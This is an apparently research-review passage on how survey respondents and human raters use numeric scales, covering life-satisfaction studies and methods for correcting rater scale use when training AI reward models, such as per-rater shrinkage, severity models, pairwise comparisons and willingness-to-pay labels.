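The ratio between two effects can change with the spacing of the scale's categories, even if both effects keep their signs under every spacing. Suppose that on a three-category scale, unemployment lowers the share of people above the bottom category by 10 percentage points and the share in the top category by 2, while a rise in income increases those shares by 2 and 4 points.

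| Lower step | Upper step | Effect of unemployment | Effect of income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.120 | 0.060 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.136 | 0.056 | −2.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.104 | 0.064 | −1.6 |

Both unequal spacings have a C of 0.2. Unemployment acts mostly at the bottom of this scale and income mostly at the top, so widening the lower step makes unemployment look worse relative to income.

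Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same pattern in the answers of 1.2 million Americans surveyed between 2008 and 2017. No spacing reverses the sign of either the unemployment or the income coefficient. With equal steps, the unemployment coefficient is 1.65 times as large as the coefficient for log income, so income would have to be multiplied by e^1.65, or about 5.2, to make up for unemployment. Someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year. With C at 0.20, the ratio can be anywhere from 1.49 to 1.91, and the extra income needed from $186,000 to $312,000. The dollar range is proportionally wider because the ratio is an exponent.

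Across nine published studies, plausible spacings put the average ratio between 2 and 5. A ratio of 2 implies extra income of about 6 times the original amount, and a ratio of 5 implies about 147 times. The larger figure is hard to believe under any spacing, which suggests that the logarithmic formula is also unreliable so far beyond ordinary incomes. Correcting for differences between people also changed this ratio in Benjamin and colleagues' newer data. Money values for unemployment therefore depend on two separate assumptions about how people use the scale.

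### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

All these calculations assume that a higher answer at least means a better life. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, challenges even that. In a Canadian survey with a 0-10 scale, people with less education were more likely to answer 0, 5 or 10:

| Education | Answered 0 | Answered 5 | Answered 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.88% | 9.1% | 26% |
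| Finished high school | 0.46% | 5.7% | 22% |
| Post-secondary | 0.27% | 3.7% | 20% |

Barrington-Leigh's explanation is that people who are less comfortable with numbers use only the bottom, middle and top of the scale, a habit called focal-value rounding. Someone who would otherwise answer 8 answers 10. If 60% of the people who answer 10 would have said 8 on the full scale, and the rest really are at 10, the average for everyone who answers 10 is 8.8. As a group, they are less satisfied than people who answer 9, and no spacing that keeps 10 above 9 can represent this.

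To estimate the effect, Barrington-Leigh fitted a model with two types of respondent, one using all eleven answers and the other only three. In the model, education and income can affect both a person's life satisfaction and which type they are likely to be. An estimated 14% of the Canadians were in the three-answer group. Accounting for them raised the coefficient for log income from 0.53 to 0.62. It also changed the estimated effect of finishing high school, with income held constant, from −0.075 to 0.060, which may help explain why so many studies find that education does little for life satisfaction. The higher income coefficient alone would lower the ratio of the unemployment coefficient to the income coefficient by about 15%.

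More rounding doesn't always mean more bias. In British data on satisfaction with pay, the model put 31% of people in the group that used only the bottom, middle and top answers. The coefficients still barely changed, because rounding up and rounding down nearly balanced.

Separating rounders from people who really are at 0, 5 or 10 depends on the model. Some better-educated people may avoid 10 because they think life could always be better, as several of Fabian and colleagues' interviewees did. That could explain the pattern at 10 but not the one at 0 and 5. In an international survey of 15-year-olds, students with lower maths scores chose 0, 5 and 10 more often, which also supports the numeracy explanation.

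### Comparing memories with records

The meaning of a rating can also change over time. If people come to expect more from life, a country's average rating may stay flat while lives improve. Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, look for this rescaling by comparing how people rated their lives at the time with how people later rated the same period.

Suppose a country's average rating was 6 in 1970. In 1975 people again rate their present lives at 6 but rate their lives in 1970 at only 5. If they remember 1970 correctly, a life that used to earn a 6 now earns a 5, so the 6 from 1975 is worth 7 on the old scale. Prati and Senik's formula adds up these corrections over successive surveys and subtracts an average memory bias each time:

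corrected rating = current rating + sum of (past rating − remembered rating) − number of intervals × memory bias.

This version assumes that the scale shifts without stretching. A version that assumes it stretches without shifting multiplies the current rating by 6/5, which gives 7.2 if there is no memory bias. The comparison provides only one number per interval, so it can't estimate both a shift and a stretch.

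Prati and Senik used polls that Cantril began in 1959 and Gallup continued. They found that Americans' corrected well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, which would resolve the Easterlin paradox. The result depends heavily on the memory bias. If people in the example remember 1970 as one point worse than it was, the corrected rating is 6 and nothing has improved. An error of 0.1 points in the bias also adds up to a full point over ten intervals.

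Memory bias is a concern. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, a study of more than 60,000 adults in four countries, Prati and Senik found that people on average understate their past happiness. Happy people overstate how much their happiness has improved, and unhappy people overstate how much it has declined, so subtracting one average bias won't correct both groups. But rescaling could produce the same gap between remembered and recorded happiness, and we can't tell from the comparison alone which is responsible. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out rescaling, because memory errors could have cancelled its effect.

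Repeating calibration questions every few years would avoid relying on memory, because a grey circle's darkness doesn't change. But these questions still wouldn't detect a change in how people use the scale if it affected only their ratings of their lives.

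## Chatbot answers scored from 0 to 100: adjusting reward models for each rater

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to learn which of two chatbot answers, X or Y, is better. Two raters have scored both answers from 0 to 100, along with two reference answers, one poor and one good.

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Poor reference | Good reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 30 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
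| Rater B | 70 | 62 | 60 | 70 |

Y has the higher average score, 71 to X's 50, but B put the two reference answers only 10 points apart. The formula for two vignettes and a straight line gives each score's position between the rater's own reference scores. For A, X is at (30 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 0.143 and Y is at 0.857. For B, X is at 1 and Y is at 0.2. The totals are 1.143 for X and 1.057 for Y, so X wins after this adjustment.

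If B had scored the reference answers 20 and 90, as A did, B's results would be 0.714 for X and 0.6 for Y. The totals would then be 0.857 for X and 1.457 for Y, so Y would win. B's scores for X and Y are the same in both cases, 8 points apart. In the first case, B uses little of the scale, so 8 points is most of the distance between a poor answer and a good one. In the second, B uses the scale as A does and only slightly prefers X. The developer can tell which case applies only from B's scores for the reference answers.

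The correction is also sensitive to small changes in B's reference scores. X wins only if those scores are less than 11.2 points apart. If B had given the good reference answer 75 instead of 70, Y would have won by 0.990 to 0.810.

### Scores without a common anchor

The PRISM dataset contains scores of this kind, but no reference answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). After a survey about their background and values, participants talked to 21 language models about topics of their own choosing. The researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about personal values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to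 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't tie later scores to earlier ones. The dataset has 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations.

Kirk and colleagues collected scores partly because a developer can turn scores into a ranking but not the reverse. They accept that scores are harder to compare between people.

Participants wrote their own prompts, so different people scored the same answer only by chance. This happened with 40 combinations of prompt and answer, most of them greetings, and 26 of the 40 had two raters. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points. In another 44 cases, one person received the same answer from two or more models, and the gap between that person's scores averaged 5.8 points. Eight people scored the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" from 21 to 100, while one person who received it from three models gave it 97, 93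 and 97.

The gap of 5.8 probably understates random error, since people usually saw the identical answers together and could match their scores, but random error is still unlikely to explain a gap of 35. Differences in scale use could explain it, but so could different standards. One person may score the greeting as perfect because there is no better reply to "hello", while another may score it near the middle because it hasn't achieved anything yet. Three people scored the answer "yes" to "Does God exist?" at 71, 17 and 17, and their beliefs may well have affected those scores more than how they use sliders.

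Kirk and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with an optimist who gives high scores and a pessimist who gives low ones. The pessimist may use the slider differently, or may come from a community that all the models serve badly. Standardising each person's scores would correct for differences in slider use, but it would also hide that a community is badly served. The researchers conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations.

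Raw and standardised scores ranked the 21 models in the same order. This is expected when the software assigns models at random, because each model then gets a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. But most individual answers have only one rater, so a reward model trained on the raw scores will underrate answers scored by strict raters.

### Fitting a line for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a reward model's scores in place of the missing reference answers. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and the method has three steps:

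1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. Raj fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 26,876 pairs of PRISM answers. For people outside the training data, it picked the answer they preferred 64% of the time.
2. For each rater, fit the line that best predicts their scores: score = shift + stretch × reward. The shift is the score the rater gives when the reward is zero. The stretch is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward, so the average stretch is not 1 here.
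3. Pull each rater's shift and stretch towards the population average, more strongly if the rater has given few scores.

The third step is called shrinkage, and it addresses the noise that makes individual corrections unreliable. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

weight = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true stretches across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated stretch. The remaining weight goes to the population average. Raj estimates τ² by taking the variance of all the estimated stretches and subtracting the average V. The shift has its own τ² and V.

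On PRISM, τ² is about 26 for stretches and 116 for shifts, and scores typically fall 23.5 points from the line. If the rewards for a rater's answers have a variance of 1, V is 23.5² divided by the number of scores, or 92 for a rater with six scores and 11 for a rater with 50. The weight on the rater's own stretch is then 0.22 with six scores and 0.70 with 50. For the shift, the weights are 0.56 and 0.91. If the average stretch is 10 and a rater with six scores has an estimated stretch of 20, the method uses a stretch of 12.2.

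Raj tested the predictions on scores left out of the fitting, for 1,394 raters with at least six scores each. The table shows the root mean squared error in points.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrunken lines reduce the error by 8.58% compared with one line for everyone. Most of this reduction comes from giving each rater a separate line, and shrinkage adds the last 0.4 points. An error of 23 points is still large on a 100-point scale, so a rater's shift and stretch leave most of the variation in their scores unexplained.

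The test was also fairly easy, because scores from one conversation could appear in both the fitting and test data. When Raj left whole conversations out of the fitting data, the gain fell to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a method that sorts raters into learned types, gained 8.13% in this harder test.

PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. The risk is greatest for people who really are unusual but have given few scores, because the method pulls them towards the average. Raj warns that these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. With about three scores per rater, PEBS did worse than using one line for everyone, but with five or more it did better. Demographic information could not replace the scores, since only gender, of six characteristics, had a detectable relationship with the shift, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Benjamin and colleagues likewise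 found that demographics explained little of the variation in scale use.

The result held up on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The error fell by 9.66% on this dataset. It contains 15,000 ratings, which suggests that everyone rated every prompt. If so, raters could be compared directly on the same prompts, but PEBS instead fits each rater's line to the reward model's scores.

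### Gains from a scrambled reward

Raj also shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers, and part of the gain remained. With shuffled scores, a rater's line is roughly flat and predicts the rater's own average, pulled somewhat towards everyone else's. This works because someone who has averaged 80 so far will probably give the next answer a high score too.

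Most of the gain on PRISM came from correcting the shift, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Correcting the stretch as well added about one percentage point, and only this part needed real reward scores. The result therefore mainly shows that people's average scores differ and that these differences last. The differences could arise because some raters are stricter, like current chatbots less, or ask harder questions.

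The method failed badly with some base models, the language models from which Raj built the reward models. These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities of an answer, such as coherence and verbosity, as if each were a rater. The table shows how the error on coherence scores changed, depending on which quality the reward model had learned to predict.

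| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% | −43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20% | −42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% | −43% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% | −43% |

In the two failures, the reward model's coherence scores clustered around one or two values. When rewards hardly vary, the data contain little information about the stretch, which Raj offers as a possible explanation for the failures. In the second column, the error fell by almost the same amount with all four base models, although none of these reward models had learned to predict coherence. This suggests that the gain came mostly from knowing the average coherence score, as it did with the shuffled rewards.

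The technique can fail, but these failures don't show how people use rating scales, because these "raters" are not people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the error fell with all three reward models that Raj tried.

### Why the preferred answer stays the same

PEBS cannot improve the reward model's accuracy at picking the answer a rater prefers. If r(X) and r(Y) are the rewards of two answers, the difference between a rater's predicted scores is

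(shift + stretch × r(X)) − (shift + stretch × r(Y)) = stretch × (r(X) − r(Y)).

If the stretch is positive, the answer with the higher reward also gets the higher predicted score. Accuracy in Raj's test was 68.34% both before and after the correction. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative stretch after shrinkage, but this didn't affect accuracy.

The equation also shows that the shift cancels when one of a rater's scores is subtracted from another. Training that depends only on this difference, as the Bradley-Terry model does, can therefore benefit only from the stretch, which accounts for little of the gain on PRISM. Raj does report that the average Bradley-Terry loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of raters account for the improvement.

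Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel which answer in each pair was better, then trained new models on these labels. Accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points with one base model and 12.9 with another. But the uncorrected reward model would have chosen the same winner in each pair for any rater with a positive stretch. Unless the new training also used the size of the differences, the improvement must come from the relabelling and not from the correction for scale use.

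In the opening example, PEBS could help predict how A and B will score a new answer. To choose one answer for both of them, the developer would instead have to convert each rater's scores to a common scale by dividing them by that rater's stretch, and would need to know that the stretch reflects how the rater uses the scale.

### Taste that looks like a narrow scale

Without a common anchor, the method can't separate differences in how raters use the scale from differences in their taste. The reward model learns from everyone's preferences combined, so its scores roughly represent the majority's taste. In this invented example, three raters score answers whose rewards are −1, 0 and 1.

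| Reward | Typical rater | Narrow scale | Different taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 56 | 76 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 64 | 84 |
| Fitted shift | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fitted stretch | 20 | 4 | 4 |

The second rater agrees with the majority but uses only 8 points of the scale. The third uses 64 points and strongly dislikes the middle answer, perhaps because it lectures the user, yet both raters get the same line. Dividing by the stretch would correct the second rater's scores, but it would magnify the third rater's already strong opinions fivefold relative to the typical rater's.

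The third rater's scores lie much further from the line, which is a warning sign, but random carelessness would also produce that scatter. PEBS calculates V with one error variance for everyone, so it would also shrink the two stretches by the same amount.

Raj describes the spread of stretches on PRISM as mostly "between-rater value differences" rather than noise in the ratings. If so, a rater's stretch largely measures how far they share the majority's taste. This matters a great deal when a developer combines people's scores, but not when predicting one person's next score, since both raters in the table will give scores that rise only slowly with the reward.

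### Severity models and overlapping answers

Educational testers have long faced a similar problem with examiners who mark essays too strictly, and researchers have begun to apply their models to AI. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the many-facet Rasch model, in which

log(chance of category k / chance of category k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold.

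The model gives each answer a quality, each rater a severity and each criterion a difficulty. Criteria need their own difficulty because factual accuracy, for example, may be easier to score well on than coverage. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give a summary 5 or 6. If a rater with the same thresholds is one unit more severe, 6 will make up 27% of the 5s and 6s they give that summary. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let thresholds vary by rater, so the model can represent someone who avoids the ends of the scale.

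The researchers applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news article summaries, which OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. Raters showed only poor to moderate agreement on the 371 summaries scored by two or more of them. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of these two models had received many of its scores from a severe rater who kept to the middle of the scale.

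There are two reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount and left the order unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint model, so it is unclear whether the 19 quality estimates share a zero point. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

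Developers increasingly use language models to score outputs, so AI raters need the same scrutiny. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a severity model separately to human and AI raters of summaries, with one set of thresholds for all the raters in each group. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied nine language models that rated hate speech. The models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the rating scale, so replacing people with AI raters changes the scale-use problem but doesn't remove it.

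Severity models need raters to overlap. If two groups of raters score entirely different answers, the model can't separate strict raters from bad answers. Some newer datasets have plenty of overlap. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgements, with 25 people rating each example. But their prompts are open-ended requests with no single correct answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". If one person gives "time is a river" 80 and another gives it 30, the second may be a harsher marker or may just like the metaphor less.

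None of these projects uses anchoring vignettes. The severity models compare raters using ordinary outputs that they have both scored, and treat each output as having the same quality for everyone. This assumes vignette equivalence for every shared output, including those that people judge differently because their values differ.

### Learning only from each rater's order

Another option is to use only the order of each person's scores and ignore their size. This removes shifts and stretches, as well as unequal steps between categories. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) developed such a method for simulated robots in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. A person watches clips of a robot moving and rates each one, for example as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2).

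In each training step, the method takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions and compares these ranks with the person's ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so the method uses a smoothed version that lets the reward model improve gradually.

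An earlier method required the researcher to choose boundaries between categories and pushed all the clips in a category towards the same predicted value. The new method needs no boundaries and lets clips in the same category have different predicted values. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and some technical conditions hold, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. The method therefore never excludes the person's true reward function, but it can't distinguish that function from others that agree with the same ratings. In tests on robot movement, including a study with human raters, the new method did better than the earlier one.

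Ratings are also an efficient way to collect comparisons. If someone rates three clips as bad, four as neutral and three as good, those ten ratings put 33 pairs of clips in order. But the order is reliable only within one person's ratings, because a strict person's "neutral" clip may be better than a lenient person's "good" one. The proof also assumes that all ratings come from one person with fixed standards. A developer with many raters would therefore have to rank each person's clips separately.

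In the opening example, A prefers Y and B prefers X, so their rankings produce a tie. Discarding the scores avoids having to interpret B's 8 points, but it leaves unknown whether they showed a strong preference.

### Rescaling from written explanations

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues tried to recover information that raters' labels left out by using the raters' own explanations. Eight crowdworkers labelled answers to questions about news articles as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained each choice. GPT-4 then turned each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using written rules that deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one.

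The researchers compared GPT-4's scores with the average scores of three experts who applied the same rules to 145 judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 8.1 points with the rules and 12.9 without them. Replacing the four labels with 100, 70, 30 and 0 gave an average difference of 10.1 points, but was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 for major omissions.

The rescaling didn't make raters agree more. The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the method preserves real differences of opinion, but the rules may also have preserved differences in scale use. If two raters notice the same missing sentence but one calls it minor and the other major, the rules put the first score at 70 or above and the second at 60 or below. GPT-4 can adjust scores within a label, but if it follows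 the rules, it can't correct for raters' different thresholds for choosing a label.

### Reference answers for people with different values

The fixed reference answers in the opening example are the closest equivalent of anchoring vignettes. Every rater would score the same prompts and answers, mixed in with their ordinary work. The correction would be valid only if these answers met both vignette assumptions.

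Vignette equivalence requires all raters to see a reference answer as equally good. This is plausible if the poor answer gets a simple fact wrong or ignores half the question. It's much less plausible for political or religious topics. Suppose the prompt is about abortion, the poor reference answer is a refusal to discuss it, and the good one is a balanced summary. Rater D wants chatbots to answer such questions and scores the refusal 20 and the summary 90. Rater C thinks chatbots should stay out of the subject and scores the refusal 60 and the summary 70. Even if C and D use the scale in exactly the same way, the formula divides C's differences by 10 and D's by 70, so a 5-point preference from C counts as much as a 35-point preference from D. If C scores the refusal above the summary, the formula reverses all of C's preferences.

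In the opening example, B also scored the reference answers 60 and 70, so the case for choosing X depends on B seeing the same difference in quality between those answers as A did.

Response consistency requires people to score the reference answers the same way they score everything else, which is harder to satisfy when the reference answers are neutral. Someone may score an answer with a wrong date at 40 but reserve scores below 20 for answers they find offensive, and a reference answer about dates won't reveal this habit. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, about two-fifths of the variation in scale use was specific to the topic. Reference answers on the same topic would capture more of this variation, but on a divisive topic they are also more likely to violate vignette equivalence.

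PRISM's survey suggests building neutral anchors from reference answers that vary in accuracy or completeness but take the same moral and political stance. Participants largely agreed that factual answers matter, rating their importance at 89 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 16. They agreed less about the importance of answers that reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. These ratings also depend on how each participant uses the scale.

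Telling everyone to judge accuracy alone could make equivalence more likely. But Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's raters no guidelines about what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions. If everyone judged every answer on accuracy alone, the scores would no longer show what people prefer. Limiting the instruction to the reference answers could lead people to use the scale differently for the rest.

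Reference answers should also look like ordinary answers, because raters who recognise a test item may give it an extreme score to show that they spotted the mistake. If ordinary answers appear four to a screen, reference answers should too, since people may exaggerate the difference between a good and a bad answer when they see only those two.

Two reference answers are too few to correct one person's scores. When PRISM participants scored the same answer twice, most differences were tiny but a few were large, and the root mean square was about 11 points. The gap between a rater's scores for one poor and one good reference answer would have an error of about this size, which is larger than B's whole gap of 10. With eight answers at each end, the error would fall to about 4 points if the errors in individual scores are independent. Shrinkage like Raj's would also help. With enough common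 reference answers, a developer could fit each rater's line to the answers' average scores instead of to a reward model.

Developers could then test vignette equivalence as Bago d'Uva and colleagues did, by checking whether the distances between reference answers vary with raters' religion, politics or country. PRISM-style profiles would make this possible.

Raters who know the formula can also gain influence by scoring the reference answers close together, because this magnifies all their other preferences. Survey respondents have little reason to do this, but raters who care how a chatbot talks about abortion might have one.

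## Comparisons, scores and willingness to pay: what reward learning gains and loses without a scale

Developers can avoid the difficulties with reference answers by asking raters only which of two answers is better, instead of collecting scores. They then don't have to work out how each rater uses a scale, and no rater can gain influence by scoring the reference answers close together. But a comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, and some decisions depend on that.

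### Why scale use cannot change a comparison

Suppose a rater privately judges answer X to be worth 4 and answer Y to be worth 5. The table shows the scores this rater would give under three reporting functions.

| Reporting function | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × quality | 40 | 50 |
| 70 + 2 × quality | 78 | 80 |
| quality squared | 16 | 25 |

Y ranks above X under any increasing reporting function r, because r(5) is greater than r(4). No shift, positive stretch or increasing curve can put X ahead. Two raters who judge the answers alike will therefore choose the same one, however differently they would have scored them. Each rater only has to apply the same standard to both answers, which is easy when they appear side by side.

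Comparisons don't remove differences in taste or stop people from making mistakes. They also give every preference the same weight, which is why raters A and B in the earlier example tied.

### A spelling error and a medical error

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6 units.

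Developers can try to recover the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives

s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of people who choose A. Shares of 90% and 99% imply leads of about 2.2 and 4.6 points. If 99% of people choose the answer without the spelling error, and 99% choose the answer without the dangerous advice, both answers get a lead of 4.6.

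Choice frequencies show how reliably people notice a difference and agree about it, not how much it matters. An answer about abortion might split raters evenly and get a lead of zero, even though both sides care a great deal. Two almost identical answers would also produce a lead of zero.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain when frequencies do measure strength. Each answer must have a fixed quality, to which each rater adds a personal bias before choosing the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair of answers. A large lead is then one that few raters' biases can overturn. A shared distribution is doubtful for the two errors, because almost anyone can spot a misspelled word but many people can't recognise a dangerous dose. If only 70% of raters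 choose the safe advice, it will get a smaller lead than the correct spelling.

Frequencies are also hard to observe. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In the training data for a reward model, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model must estimate the strength of a preference from similar answers to other prompts, for example by learning that misspelled answers usually lose.

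Raters who only compare answers can still differ in how noisy their choices are. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference between two answers' rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number σ that depends on the rater's characteristics. If answer A's reward is one point higher, a rater with a σ of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and a rater with a σ of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. This σ resembles the stretch in a rater's use of a scale and is just as ambiguous, since a low value could mean that the rater is careless, lacks expertise or cares little about the difference. Doubling every σ and halving every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers have to fix part of σ in advance. A developer who ignores differences in noise will take the inconsistent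 choices of noisy raters as evidence that the answers are close in quality.

### Why order alone cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the model a developer most prefers if it uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof imagines two models and two possible developers:

1. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, say a medical one, and the second model gives the better answer to another, say one about spelling.
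2. One developer cares more about the medical prompt and prefers the first model. The other cares more about the spelling prompt and prefers the second.
3. Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical.
4. A training method that receives identical data must treat both developers the same way, so it can't give each of them the right model.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

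The theorem matters only if no available model makes both improvements. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that real training involves such trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model on comparisons. The average fit improved, but 27% of the examples had a worse fit at the end than at the start. Some of these may have worsened for other reasons, such as mistaken labels.

The proof also assumes that comparisons contain no random error. If people made random errors in exactly the way Bradley-Terry assumes, enough repeated comparisons would reveal how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum therefore argue against the Bradley-Terry assumption too. When they asked people directly how strong their preferences were, the reported strengths were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. This is weak evidence, because the assumption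 is about the random part of a choice between two particular answers, not about how strengths vary across thousands of different pairs.

Developers can learn the strength of people's preferences from order if they instead ask, "Which of these two improvements matters more?" The answers would distinguish the two developers in the proof and would not be affected by scale use. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings are enough to determine everything about a person's rewards except the unit and the zero point.

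Kaufmann and colleagues propose inferring such rankings from response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Their method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict a larger gap in reward between the two answers when the choice was faster. It compares times only within one rater, so a slow reader's preferences don't look weak. With simulated choices and response times, it needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match Bradley-Terry training. Real response times may be a poorer guide, because long or difficult answers take longer to read whatever the reader prefers. In their experiment with language models, they used agreement between raters instead.

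### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers who had labelled chatbot answers before. For each prompt, the labellers ranked two answers and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, using prompts and answers from public datasets. Labellers said that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a comparison alone.

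A willingness-to-pay amount describes the difference between two answers, so any shift in how a labeller uses the scale cancels out. Differences in stretch remain, because one labeller may name larger amounts than another for everything. Whitfill and Slocum remove these differences by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation.

Some of the extreme values are sensible. For the prompt "What are some common data structures?", one answer was a proper list and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The labeller valued the difference at 6.34 after this rescaling. Another pair contained two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other, and the difference was worth 0.13.

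The researchers compared two ways of training a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons and needs no separate reward model. It treats the increase in an answer's probability since the start of training, measured on a logarithmic scale, as the answer's reward. Whitfill and Slocum's version, CDPO, uses the same implicit reward but makes the difference between two answers match the stated amount, by minimising

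(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer − amount)².

On held-out pairs, CDPO predicted the amounts with a squared error 55.92% lower than DPO's. The amounts therefore seem to contain information that the comparisons lack, but the figure probably overstates how much, because CDPO is trained to minimise this error and DPO isn't. For example, if a model's predictions vary as much as the amounts do, both average zero, and their correlation is 0.2, multiplying every prediction by 0.2 would cut the squared error by 40% without adding any information. The correlation between predictions and amounts would be a clearer test, since it doesn't depend on how widely the predictions vary.

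### From amounts to better models

In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. Labellers gave comparisons, willingness-to-pay amounts and an overall preference between the models. Over 401 trials, CDPO selected the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%.

The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. Judging by the reported percentages, labellers were indifferent in 12 of these, and CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36. This is the most direct evidence that amounts help with trade-offs. However, the researchers had piloted several versions and expanded this one after promising results, so CDPO's advantage may be partly luck.

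A second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model and treated its scores as the truth. CDPO learned from the exact difference between two scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. CDPO's answers received 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. This shows how useful preference strengths can be when they contain no errors and all come from one scale, conditions that the amounts people give don't meet.

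The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the labellers' real judgements. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model favoured the better of two answers.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
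| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO gave up some accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. Guessing would get 50% in the first row, so neither method was much better than chance on ordinary pairs. The results varied a lot with one training setting, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At a lower value, CDPO's accuracy on all pairs was 65% and DPO's was 50%, while at a higher value both fell to 34%. CDPO stayed ahead on the weighted measures at all three values. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 55% higher than DPO's, but the gain was only 2.1 percentage points.

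### What an amount of money assumes

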